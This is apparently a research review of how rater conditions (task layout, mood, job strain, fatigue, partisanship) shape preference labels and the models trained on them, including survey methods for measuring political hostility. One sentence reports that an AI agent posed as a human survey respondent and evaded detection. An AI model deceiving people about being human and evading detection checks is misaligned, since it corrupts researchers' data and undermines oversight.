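Screen layout is easier to assign at random than mood. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American raters to five versions of a task in which raters marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. One version put all the choices for a tweet on a single screen. Two versions asked about hate speech and offensive language on consecutive screens, one in each order. The other two had raters answer one question for all their tweets before starting on the other.

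The same 3,000 tweets got different labels in different versions. Raters marked 26.8% as hate speech with the single screen, but 33.5% when they labeled all their tweets for hate speech first. For offensive language, the share ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on each version's labels, and the models' predictions also differed. For offensive language, the predictions of the model trained on single-screen labels differed most from the others' and were the least accurate on test labels from all five versions combined.

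This experiment is the strongest evidence here that something unrelated to an item can change its label and affect a trained model. The highest and lowest layouts differed by about 7 percentage points for both hate speech and offensive language. Each layout affected everyone who used it, so hiring more raters would not have removed the difference. However, the models were classifiers rather than reward models, and a rater's mood may affect labels much less than the task's layout does. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises a related study in which raters also became slightly less likely to mark a statement as hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

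### Mood as information

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore argued in 1983 that mood affects judgment because people often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it, and can mistake a feeling they already had for a reaction to the thing itself. In one of their studies, interviewers phoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, presumably because people then recognised the source of their mood and discounted it.

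Later tests have found much less evidence that mood shapes judgements of life satisfaction. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans. Most weather conditions made no difference, and the few effects they found were tiny. In 2017, Yap and colleagues reported nine tests of the claim. The effects were smaller than the early studies had suggested and did not appear consistently.

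The theory would have limited relevance to preference labels even if the early results had held up. "How satisfied are you with your life?" is a vague question that invites people to consult their feelings, whereas a rater choosing between two answers about a landlord has both texts on the screen. A cheerful rater who mistakes their good mood for a reaction to the answers should think better of both, so the effect on the choice between them would mostly cancel out. The theory applies better to thumbs-up buttons and star ratings, where people judge one response at a time.

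Mood may also change what people notice. Shen and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment that used music to put people in a depressed or elated mood and showed them drawn or photographed faces. People who felt more depressed saw more sadness in some of the faces. A similar effect could still influence a comparison between two responses if a gloomy rater read one of them as colder than it was.

In the Polish study, the 40 raters who labelled texts also filled in questionnaires about their feelings. Those who reported more negative feelings tended to score texts as more negative than other raters did. This is some evidence that mood affects labels, but it compares different people, and someone who often feels low may read texts differently even when their mood is good.

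### Choosing raters by mood

If mood did affect labels, a developer might want to send work only to raters who are feeling well. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Coimbra, proposes a system that chooses raters partly by mood. In active learning, a model selects which items people label next, so that fewer labels are needed. For each item, the system ranks the available raters by past accuracy, current mood and fatigue, and picks the highest-ranked one.

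The thesis reports that this produced fewer labelling errors than using past accuracy alone. However, all the raters were simulated. Mortágua created three groups of 30, with an average accuracy of about 75%, and gave each rater a mood from 1 to 10 that varied over the working day. Accuracy rose by 6% for each point above a rater's usual mood and fell by 6% for each point below it. Fatigue lowered accuracy by another 2% or 4% after 50 labels, and again after every further 20.

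The simulation makes mood affect accuracy, so a system that can see these moods will do better than one that can't. The result shows that the ranking method can exploit such a link, but not that the link exists outside the simulation. The 6% is an assumption. Studies had found that happier people were about 12% more productive at tasks such as adding numbers, and Mortágua halved that figure because productivity includes speed as well as accuracy.

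The idea is also hard to apply to preference labels. The simulated raters classified wines, tumours and handwritten digits, which all had recorded answers. When two responses differ mainly in tone, there may be no right answer for a cheerful rater to give more often. Selecting only cheerful raters would also make the raters' moods more alike. If cheerful people prefer a chattier style, their labels would favour that style more than labels from raters in a mixture of moods.

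### The missing experiment

A direct test would put some raters in a good or bad mood, leave others alone, and ask all of them to compare the same AI responses. No such experiment seems to have appeared on arXiv, where most AI research is first posted, although a psychology journal may have published one.

Two experiments come fairly close to testing whether mood changes ratings. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), people praised ChatGPT, blamed it or expressed anger at it while completing tasks. The researchers examined how its answers changed and the tone of the emails people then wrote to a coworker, but not whether an angry user rates the same answer differently. *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (2014) did collect ratings. Participants talked to versions of a chatbot with different emotional tones, and the tone changed both how they felt and how they rated the bot. Because the bot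 behaved differently in each version, the ratings may reflect what it wrote rather than participants' moods.

An experiment on preference labels would also have to check separately whether the rater's state shifts and whether that shift changes the recorded label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this distinction because the first can happen without the second. A rater who has just read something upsetting may feel worse and still choose the same response.

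## Do stress, fatigue and distressing work change what raters prefer?

Job strain is a more plausible source of lasting, shared bias than a bad mood. A mood may lift within an hour, but strain from a stressful job can last for months and may also affect colleagues who do the same work. Researchers have measured this strain mostly in content moderators, who review violent, hateful or sexual posts for online platforms. They know much less about strain in people who compare chatbots' responses.

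### Distress among content moderators

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. On a scale of psychological distress, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and about a third scored high enough to suggest clinical depression. In an earlier online survey, 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, but moderators upset by their jobs may have been more likely to answer it.

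More than a quarter of the 160 moderators said that every day they saw material they found distressing. Their distress scores were 4.5 to 4.7 points higher, out of 40, than those of moderators who saw it less often, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether the material caused the distress. Someone who is already struggling may find more of the same material distressing. Of the 89 people who had moved to moderation from customer support, half said the move had improved their wellbeing.

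*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs and found little change over time. A resilience programme was part of their working day. Secondary traumatic stress, the strain of dealing with other people's trauma, averaged 21.1 on a scale from 10 to 50 in the first three months and 21.2 among those surveyed about a year later. Burnout rose slightly.

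The near-identical averages are a little misleading, because only 131 people took the last survey. Those 131 had started at an average of 20.2, so their scores rose by about a point, which was not statistically significant. The people missing from the last survey had started higher, at about 21.8. TaskUs employees ran the study, which had no comparison group, and the company screens applicants for psychological risk before hiring them. The results therefore can't show whether the programme helped or what happens to moderators without such support.

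### Conditions in AI training work

Research on AI training work has more evidence about pay and pace than about symptoms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the US union Communications Workers of America, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and 23% had health insurance through their employer. More than half of those who worked to a time estimate felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been trained enough to do. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) describes underpaid workers in Kenya behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots.

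Other AI trainers are well paid but have little security. A feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who lost her marketing work to AI and joined the data company Mercor. The company paused her first project two days after she started, then cancelled it. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. She rated chatbot conversations on qualities such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions, and worked until she could no longer stay awake. This is close to preference work, but the strain came from insecurity and long hours rather than violent material, so findings about moderators may not apply to workers like her. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a similar workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates.

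The closest measurements of wellbeing come from *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. Raters chose between Sparrow's responses, tried to provoke it into breaking rules, and judged whether it had broken them. After provoking or judging tasks that involved harmful language, a survey asked raters whether the tasks had affected their wellbeing more than similar tasks without such language. Raters answered "more" in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%) about provoking the chatbot, and 13 of the 209 raters who judged rule-breaking (6.2%) gave the same answer.

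The effect was much larger in an earlier project, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), where 62.3% of people who labelled toxic text said it was worse for their wellbeing than similar work without it. Part of the gap may arise because that study surveyed most people several times and kept each person's worst answer, whereas the 2.3% is a share of all completed surveys. Sparrow's raters could also skip tasks, and their work mixed harmful topics with harmless ones. The developers suspected that this had helped but did not test it. Workers quoted in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) likewise said that positive content relieved some of the strain of toxic content, which had made them willing to work fewer hours.

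Provoking a model may be distressing in a different way from reading what other people have posted. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that testers have to invent ways of getting harmful material out of a model, document what appears, and start again. Some of Sparrow's raters felt bad about what they had typed and left comments saying they didn't believe it.

### Do labels change as the work goes on?

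Tired raters might become less careful, which would add random error, or their judgments might all shift in the same direction. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa (*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*). Agreement beyond chance fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

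The researchers suspected that two of the students had begun to label on autopilot, because they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. This is weak evidence, because given how common each label was, tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 by chance. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they sped up most early on, while agreement was still high.

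Agreement was much more closely related to the time between the students' labels. It was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The long gaps came mostly in the later batches, which coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, so the effects of delay, fatigue and academic pressure are hard to separate. The near-perfect agreement within a minute might also mean that the students were sitting together, although they were supposed to work independently. Lower agreement also doesn't show that the students' judgments shifted in the same direction.

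In a much smaller check for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers, including whether they found them annoying. One marked 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so gradual tiredness probably doesn't explain the rise. The rater's mood might have changed, or the results of the first batch, which the researchers had analysed before the second began, might have had an influence. When 80 passages came up again unannounced, this person gave 67 of them the same label as before, and the other person 61.

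Repeated exposure to toxic content could also change how severe it seems. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared raters with different experiences of online abuse. Those who had witnessed toxic content had 0.78 times the odds of rating a new comment as toxic, while those who had been its target had 1.48 times the odds. If a comment would otherwise have a 50% chance of being rated toxic, those chances would be about 44% and 60%, respectively.

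The lower figure fits desensitisation, in which people who have seen worse find a comment mild by comparison. But the study compared different people rather than following the same people as their exposure grew. The raters also described their experiences after labelling, so the comments they had just read may have influenced their answers. Desensitisation could also explain the slight drop, summarised by Beck, in hateful and offensive labels over the task, but so could tiredness.

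Desensitisation might make raters more willing to choose a useful but harsh response over a gentler one, but none of these studies tested that. Their evidence is about labels for single items, and a general change in how severely a rater judges would mostly cancel out when the rater compares two responses.

### Stress and the pull of immediate rewards

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to value immediate comfort over advice that may help later. Psychologists have studied a loosely similar choice, between a small sum of money now and a larger sum later.

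*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 experiments that put some people under stress, for instance by having them hold a hand in very cold water or give a speech to an unfriendly panel. Participants then made choices such as €20 now or €40 in a month. Stress had no clear effect. The average difference was −0.18 standard deviations, slightly towards patience (95% confidence interval −0.57 to 0.20). An earlier review of 16 studies had found that more stressed people preferred the immediate reward, with a moderate-to-large effect. But most of those studies did not compare people put under stress with an unstressed group, and some measured stress with questionnaires about people's lives.

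The disagreement between the reviews matters for the hypothesis, which is about strain lasting weeks or months. Ten minutes of cold water doesn't reproduce that well. Questionnaires about stressful lives come closer, and Forbes and colleagues mention another review that found a small correlation (0.14) between symptoms of post-traumatic stress and a preference for immediate rewards. But such correlations can't show that stress changed anyone's choices. A shortage of money, for example, could make people both stressed and keen to be paid now.

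Individual experiments on brief stress also had conflicting results. *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* compared 99 stressed participants with 93 others on tasks involving risk, generosity, honesty and reasoning. The differences ranged from 0.03 to 0.28 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant. With groups of that size, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so smaller effects remain possible. In *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that stressed men chose options with long-term rewards less often. Their participants faced uncertain outcomes, while participants in the experiments that Forbes and colleagues pooled were told the sums and delays, which may explain some of the difference.

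### The validation hypothesis

Suppose a user writes that they haven't slept since their father's funeral. One response spends several sentences on the grief, mirroring the user's feelings and affirming them without reservation. The other offers a sentence of sympathy, then moves on to sleep habits and bereavement counselling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters under sustained strain will tend to choose the first. They call its style "survival level emotional authenticity" and the move towards advice or outside help "redirection".

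The expectation that distress changes what raters prefer comes partly from the theory of mood as information and partly from attachment theory, developed by the psychiatrist John Bowlby, in which distress makes people seek closeness and safety. A distressed rater might find prolonged comfort more appealing and a quick referral to a counsellor colder.

Strain could affect preference labels in two ways. Workers could carry it over from other tasks, such as safety labelling, or the preference work could itself be distressing because users write about abuse, violence or self-harm. Carry-over requires the same people to do both kinds of work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found no public record of how often they do, and Anthropic's account of its crowd workers doesn't rule out that some do both. The effect of carried-over strain should depend on a rater's earlier assignments, while strain from the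 preference work should change a rater's choices as distressing prompts accumulate within a session.

The hypothesis comes with five predictions:

| Prediction | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The longer raters' total exposure to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Companies' private records of individual raters |
| 2. A model's validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest on neutral questions | Responses from any available model |
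| 3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on trauma-related prompts and least on neutral ones | Models with known rater conditions |
| 4. On distressing prompts, models affected by rater strain validate more, relative to redirecting, than models trained under standard conditions | Models with known rater conditions |
| 5. On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a formulaic refusal | Models with known rater conditions |

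Outsiders can currently test only the second prediction. They could test the last three without individual raters' records, but they would need to know how the raters behind each model worked, and developers seldom publish that.

### Would strain really favour validation?

The paper contains no data from raters, and the effect may not go in the direction it predicts. Attachment theory describes what people in distress want for themselves, whereas a rater is judging a reply to a stranger. For the prediction to hold, raters would have to respond to the comfort as if it were meant for them. If their written instructions favour practical help, strain would also have to outweigh those instructions.

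Long exposure might even have the opposite effect. Savio and colleagues describe an experiment in which moderators looked at cute and awe-inspiring pictures during their breaks. Those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress, which the researchers attributed to compassion fatigue, a reduced ability to empathise. A rater with compassion fatigue might find a long, effusive reply irritating and prefer a brisk one. The first prediction, that the preference for validation rises steadily, would then fail even though strain was changing the labels.

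The second prediction is a weak test for a different reason. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with a simple alternative in which training makes a model about equally warmer on every topic, but few developers would want that. A company might tell raters to reward comfort before advice when users are grieving, and plain answers elsewhere. Well-rested raters who followed those instructions would produce the same pattern the hypothesis predicts.

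Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that deliberate design could produce such a style, but they also list other possible causes. The style may come from the model's original training text or from the example answers used in fine-tuning, before anyone compares two responses. Later training or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) can strengthen or suppress it. Some users may also see warmth that isn't in the text, especially when a model speaks aloud. Public complaints that GPT-4o's successors felt colder fit the third prediction, but they would fit a change in design equally well.

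AI judges make it harder to trace why a model is validating. The open model family Tülu 3, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to study, was trained on example answers partly written by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o also rated the new responses in its preference data. If the finished model is strongly validating, it may have acquired that style from GPT-4o, even if no person under strain labelled its responses. GPT-4o's style could have come from its own raters, designers or training text.

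Only the first of the five predictions directly concerns raters' choices. Even private records might not settle it, because a company may give its experienced raters harder or more sensitive conversations, so the task would change along with the exposure. A randomised experiment would avoid this problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest inducing stress in some raters, but such a study would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

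## How do surveys measure partisanship and hostility between parties?

Political scientists have asked Americans about their party loyalties in much the same words for decades. A company that wants to know its raters' politics could borrow existing questions about party identification, left-right self-placement, and particular issues, along with the feeling thermometer. These measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same person.

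### Four ways to ask

Surveys usually measure party identification in two steps. People first say whether they think of themselves as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Democrats and Republicans then say whether they identify strongly with their party, and independents say whether they feel closer to one party. The answers form a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Most independents lean towards a party, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), so without the second question a company would group these leaners with the few people who lean towards neither party.

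In left-right self-placement, people put themselves on a numbered scale, which in the US usually runs from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. This takes seconds, but the answers are comparable only if everyone means the same thing by the labels. Someone might choose the midpoint because they have moderate views, because their strong views point in different directions, or because they have never thought about it. Questions about gun control, immigration or health care avoid the labels, but a survey needs many such questions, and they go out of date.

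On a feeling thermometer, people rate a party from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither warm nor cold. Subtracting the rating of the opposing party from the rating of one's own gives a score for affective polarisation, the gap in warmth between the two. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 scores

80 − 25 = 55

The average gap between American partisans' ratings of their own party and the other party grew from 24 points in 1980 to 51 in 2020, according to *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023). The figures come from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The gap grew mainly because partisans rated the other party more coldly. The share who gave it a zero rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020.

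A person who rated their own party 60 and the other 5 would also score 55, despite being lukewarm about their own side and far colder towards the other. A company should therefore keep both ratings as well as the difference.

### When the measures disagree

Imagine a rater who answers all four kinds of question:

| Measure | Her answer | What the company would record |
|---|---|---|
| Party identification | Independent, but closer to the Democrats | A Democrat with the follow-up, an independent without it |
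| Self-placement | 4 out of 7 | A moderate |
| Issue positions | For public health insurance and tighter limits on immigration | Left on one issue, right on the other |
| Thermometers | Democratic Party 40, Republican Party 15 | A gap of 25, with both ratings cold |

Her thermometer ratings are not unusual. Political Wire's *Democrats Lead by 26 Points Among Double Haters* (2026) describes a June poll of 2,000 Americans in which about one in five registered voters rated both parties below 50. These voters still favoured the Democrats for the 2026 midterms by 55% to 29%. People can also disagree about policies such as welfare without hating each other, and *Partisan Animosity as Blame* describes policy views and hostility as only moderately related.

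The most useful measure probably depends on which responses raters compare. Feelings about the parties could matter most when two responses describe a senator differently, but a rater's view of immigration is likely to predict their choice better when the responses differ in how they present the case for limiting immigration.

### Party leaders or ordinary voters?

The thermometer question doesn't specify whether to rate a party's politicians or its voters. In 2019, the political scientists James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky found that ratings of the other party mostly reflect people's views of its politicians (cited in Hernández, Anduiza and Rico, 2021, *Affective polarization and the salience of elections*).

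The wording of the question may affect the score. The ANES asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans" until 1982 and has since asked about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party". In 2024, ANES respondents who filled in the survey themselves rated the opposing party at roughly 18 to 20 on average. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood asked about "Democrats" instead in *Did the 2024 Election Change American Attitudes About Democracy?* (2024), and Republicans gave them 30.3. The two surveys used different samples, so wording may explain only part of the difference.

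Druckman, Klar and colleagues argue in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* (2022) that vague survey questions exaggerate hostility because they lead people to picture an inaccurate stereotype of the other party's members. A rater could give the Republican Party a very low score and still judge a reply to a Republican user as fairly as any other reply.

*Beyond Valence* explains that thermometers measure only whether feelings are positive or negative. Anger, fear and contempt could all produce a low rating such as 10, but they might affect a rater's choices differently.

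### Answers that cheer for a side

Some survey answers express party loyalty more than belief. Republicans tend to overestimate inflation and unemployment under a Democratic president, and Democrats do the same under a Republican one. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested how much of this bias was an expression of loyalty by paying some people small sums for correct answers to factual questions. In the first of two experiments, payment narrowed the gap between the parties' answers by about 55%, according to a summary quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded*.

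The second experiment also paid participants for answering "don't know". Payment again sharply reduced the partisan gap, and people often recognised that they didn't know the answer. Without payment, some of them had presumably picked whichever answer made their party look good.

Paying raters for accuracy only works when there is a right answer. A company could pay raters for choosing the response that gives the correct unemployment rate, but not for choosing between two opinions of a president. Raters can use those comparisons to cheer for their own side too, because they lose nothing by choosing the response that praises it.

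Many ordinary poll questions have the same problem. In the November Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026), 56% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats said the country was on the right track. These figures don't show whether respondents were cheering for their party or really disagreed about how the country is doing.

### Interviewers and refusals

People report colder feelings about the other party online than to an interviewer. The ANES used both methods in 2012 and 2016, and Tyler and Iyengar found that the average gap between the parties was wider online, by 7.9 points in 2012 and 8.8 points in 2016. Good Authority attributes the difference to people softening their negative views in front of an interviewer. Tyler and Iyengar think this is plausible, but they don't rule out that people exaggerate online.

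The difference also distorts the long-term trend, because the 2020 survey had no face-to-face interviews. Tyler and Iyengar estimate that hostility would have risen 18.9 points since 1980 if all interviews had been face to face, compared with the 27.1 points measured with mixed methods. Raters would answer on a screen, so a company that compared them with people interviewed in person could wrongly conclude that its raters were unusually hostile.

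Refusals also affect the results. The ANES response rate fell from about 80% in 1964 to just under 50% in 2020, and the people who decline are less attentive to politics and less likely to have a party. Tyler and Iyengar found more strong partisans in the ANES than in the General Social Survey, which asks much less about politics. Correcting for this reduced the rise since 1978 only slightly, from 30.9 points to 29.3.

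In the same study, 1,164 participants from the General Social Survey answered ANES questions. Strong partisans were about as polarised in one survey as in the other, and the same was true of weaker partisans. Refusals therefore seem to distort the mix of strong and weak partisans more than they distort the measured feelings of either group. Raters may behave differently, though, because they might worry that their answers will affect whether they get more work.

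### Does hostility rise and fall with elections?

If hostility between parties surged at every election, partisanship would be partly a temporary state of the rater, and labels collected near an election might differ from labels collected at other times. Hernández and colleagues looked for this surge in 99 post-election surveys from 42 countries. They compared people interviewed soon after the vote with people interviewed later, adjusting for characteristics such as age and employment.

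An index of affective polarisation fell from 2.50 just after an election to 2.06 about nine months later, a drop of 0.40 standard deviations. Over about 125 days, people's rating of their favourite party fell by 0.45 points out of 10, and their rating of their least favourite rose by 0.38. On a 100-point scale, the gap between the two ratings would shrink by about 8 points.

American studies have found smaller changes. *Election Outcomes and Affective Polarization in the United States* (Phillips and Warner, 2026) compares interviews with the same people before and after seven presidential elections. Among supporters of the losing party, the gap between their ratings of the two parties shrank by 3.7 points out of 100, while among the winners it hardly changed. The losers rated their own party 5.1 points lower and the winning party 1.4 points lower. The second interview used a scale from 0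 to 10 instead of the thermometer, but the researchers' checks suggest that this made the drop look smaller than it was.

Neil Fasching, Yphtach Lelkes and colleagues studied 66,000 interviews and found that hostility hardly changed around the 2022 midterms, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's summary, *A New Study Shows That Political Polarization Between Americans Stays Consistent*. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* also reports that affective polarisation moved by only one or two points from month to month. In 2024, Holliday and colleagues found no overall change. Democrats became about 5% colder towards fellow Democrats and Republicans about 5% warmer towards Democrats, but neither shift was statistically significant among the 403 people interviewed both before and after the vote.

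Beliefs about the election moved much more. Before the 2024 vote, 13.8% of Republicans expected the result to reflect voters' preferences accurately, and afterwards 63.2% thought it had. Feelings can also change a lot over longer periods. The share of Democrats with a favourable view of their own party fell from 85% in September 2024 to 67% in October 2025, then was 70% in an AP-NORC poll reported by Fox News (2026). Distrust of the other side doesn't always subside between elections. CCCR (2026), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, found that Democrats and Republicans distrusted opposing partisans in their states more in 2026 than in autumn 2024.

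Passing moods have little clear effect on hostility between parties. *The (Null) Effects of Happiness on Affective Polarization* reports five experiments with 5,831 people in total. All five experiments induced happiness, and two also induced anger and anxiety, but none of these emotions changed affective polarisation. An earlier study, *Seeing Red*, found that anger strengthened the link between Republican identification and partisan attitudes, so moods may still affect particular groups.

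Even deliberate attempts to reduce hostility have small effects that fade quickly. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) describes an analysis of 77 such treatments, from correcting misperceptions to arranging conversations with opponents. The treatments improved feelings towards the other party by 5.3% on average, and three-quarters of the initial reduction in hostility disappeared within a week.

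Hostility between American parties seems to be mostly a stable trait, though it shifts temporarily by perhaps a few points around a presidential election. Raters' labels could still change while their hostility scores stay steady, because a campaign could make them think about party more often, or bring them more political prompts, without changing how they feel about either party.

### Who is on the panels, and who is answering?

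Crowdwork panels may not match the population politically. In 2012, the political scientists Adam Berinsky, Gregory Huber and Gabriel Lenz found that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were younger and more liberal than the public. That finding is old and doesn't cover raters hired through specialist vendors.

Current figures on online workers' politics are hard to find. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared their sample with 168,243 active workers on the research platform Prolific in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. The available data covered nine characteristics, including age, education and nationality, but none was political. Pollsters who use online panels often correct for a political imbalance. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll, for example, weights its answers by party and ideology where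 necessary. A company that has never asked its raters about politics can't check whether it needs such a correction.

Survey answers may also come from a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records and found AI help in about 1% of 712,930 submissions. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. More than half of the affected submissions involved help with subjective content, such as attitudes or preferences, and about half involved help with choices, ratings or exact answers. The true rate could be higher because the study did not cover other chatbots.

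AI-assisted and automated responses seem to be much more common on Mechanical Turk than on other survey platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in total and found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Another study, reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, looked for surveys completed entirely by software. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were so poor that they probably came from older scripts rather than chatbots. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which outside researchers can't test.

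Other evidence shows that contamination happens but not how common it is. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-written ones. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could evade detection while posing as a human respondent. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that such warnings overstate the danger, though one member of the group works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

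The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes workers abroad who pose as eligible participants and buy other people's Mechanical Turk accounts. A worker pretending to be American would have to make up a party affiliation. If enough raters did this, differences between Democrats and Republicans would look smaller than they are.

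### What to ask raters, and when

A company with American raters could ask them the two-step party question, a self-placement question, and a few questions on issues that come up in its prompts. It could add feeling thermometers for both parties, and another pair for ordinary Democratic and Republican voters, to separate feelings about politicians from feelings about voters. Raters should be able to decline to answer, and the company should record how many do.

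Choosing when to ask raters about their politics is harder. Asking just before labelling could remind them of their party as they start to judge political responses. Asking just afterwards would avoid that, but the responses they have just judged might influence how they describe their politics.

Tyler and Iyengar gave 500 people about 40 political questions and another 500 people questions about phones, food and leisure, then asked everyone to rate the parties. The political questions did not widen the gap between the parties' ratings (estimated effect −2.7 points, standard error 3.0). But both groups had answered the party identification question about seven minutes before rating the parties, so the experiment doesn't isolate that question's effect. It also didn't test whether political questions change how people judge something else afterwards, which is the risk for preference labels.

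It is probably safest to ask raters about politics when they sign up, days or weeks before they label anything, and to place the political questions among ordinary background ones. Tyler and Iyengar took a similar precaution by determining each person's party from an answer that the pollster YouGov had collected before the experiment. A company could repeat the thermometer questions after a major election, in a session with no labelling.

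Outside two-party systems, subtracting one rating from another no longer works, because there are several opposing parties. The index that Hernández and colleagues used measures how unevenly a person likes all the parties:

spread = √(Σ vₚ × (likeₚ − average)²)

Here likeₚ is the person's rating of party p from 0 to 10, vₚ is the party's share of the vote, and the average is weighted by vote share too. Suppose three parties have 40%, 35% and 25% of the vote, and someone rates them 8, 5 and 2. The average is 5.45 and the spread is about 2.4. An American who rated two equally large parties 8 and 2.5 would have a spread of 2.75, which is half the gap of 5.5 between the ratings, so a company can't compare spreads with gaps directly.

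The other measures are also hard to compare across countries. Thirteen of the 99 surveys that Hernández and colleagues used had no follow-up question for leaners. "Liberal" usually means left-wing in the US, but in much of Europe it can mean favouring free markets. The effects of elections also differ. Phillips and Warner cite studies of Canada and Israel in which the winning side warmed towards its opponents, whereas in the US the losers cooled towards their own party.

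Raters may also judge responses about a country other than their own. A rater in Kenya may have firm views on American gun laws or the American president without identifying with an American party, so asking about issues and named politicians would be more useful than asking about party identification.

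## Do liberal and conservative raters train different models?

Liberals and conservatives label some responses differently, and models trained on their labels can differ too. The models differed only slightly when researchers trained them on real people's ratings, but much more when the ratings came from simulated raters who always followed their party's majority.

### From toxic posts to chatbot answers

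The early evidence came from toxicity labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, compared raters' beliefs with how toxic they found social media posts. More conservative raters were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Because these differences ran in opposite directions, averaging over both kinds of post could have hidden the political gap.

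In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected about 180,000 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) explains that participants judged the answers' slant head to head, without seeing the models' names. Participants, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent, participants saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

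A judgement about slant is not a preference label, though. A Democrat can recognise that an answer leans left and still choose it.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring preferences. The researchers took 200 questions about 20 contested issues from Reddit posts and collected eight answers to each. Five leading models each gave their ordinary answer. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. In the survey, 7,434 Americans gave their own position on four of the issues and then rated one answer on each. The table shows their average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

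| Answer | Conservative side of the issue | Liberal side of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

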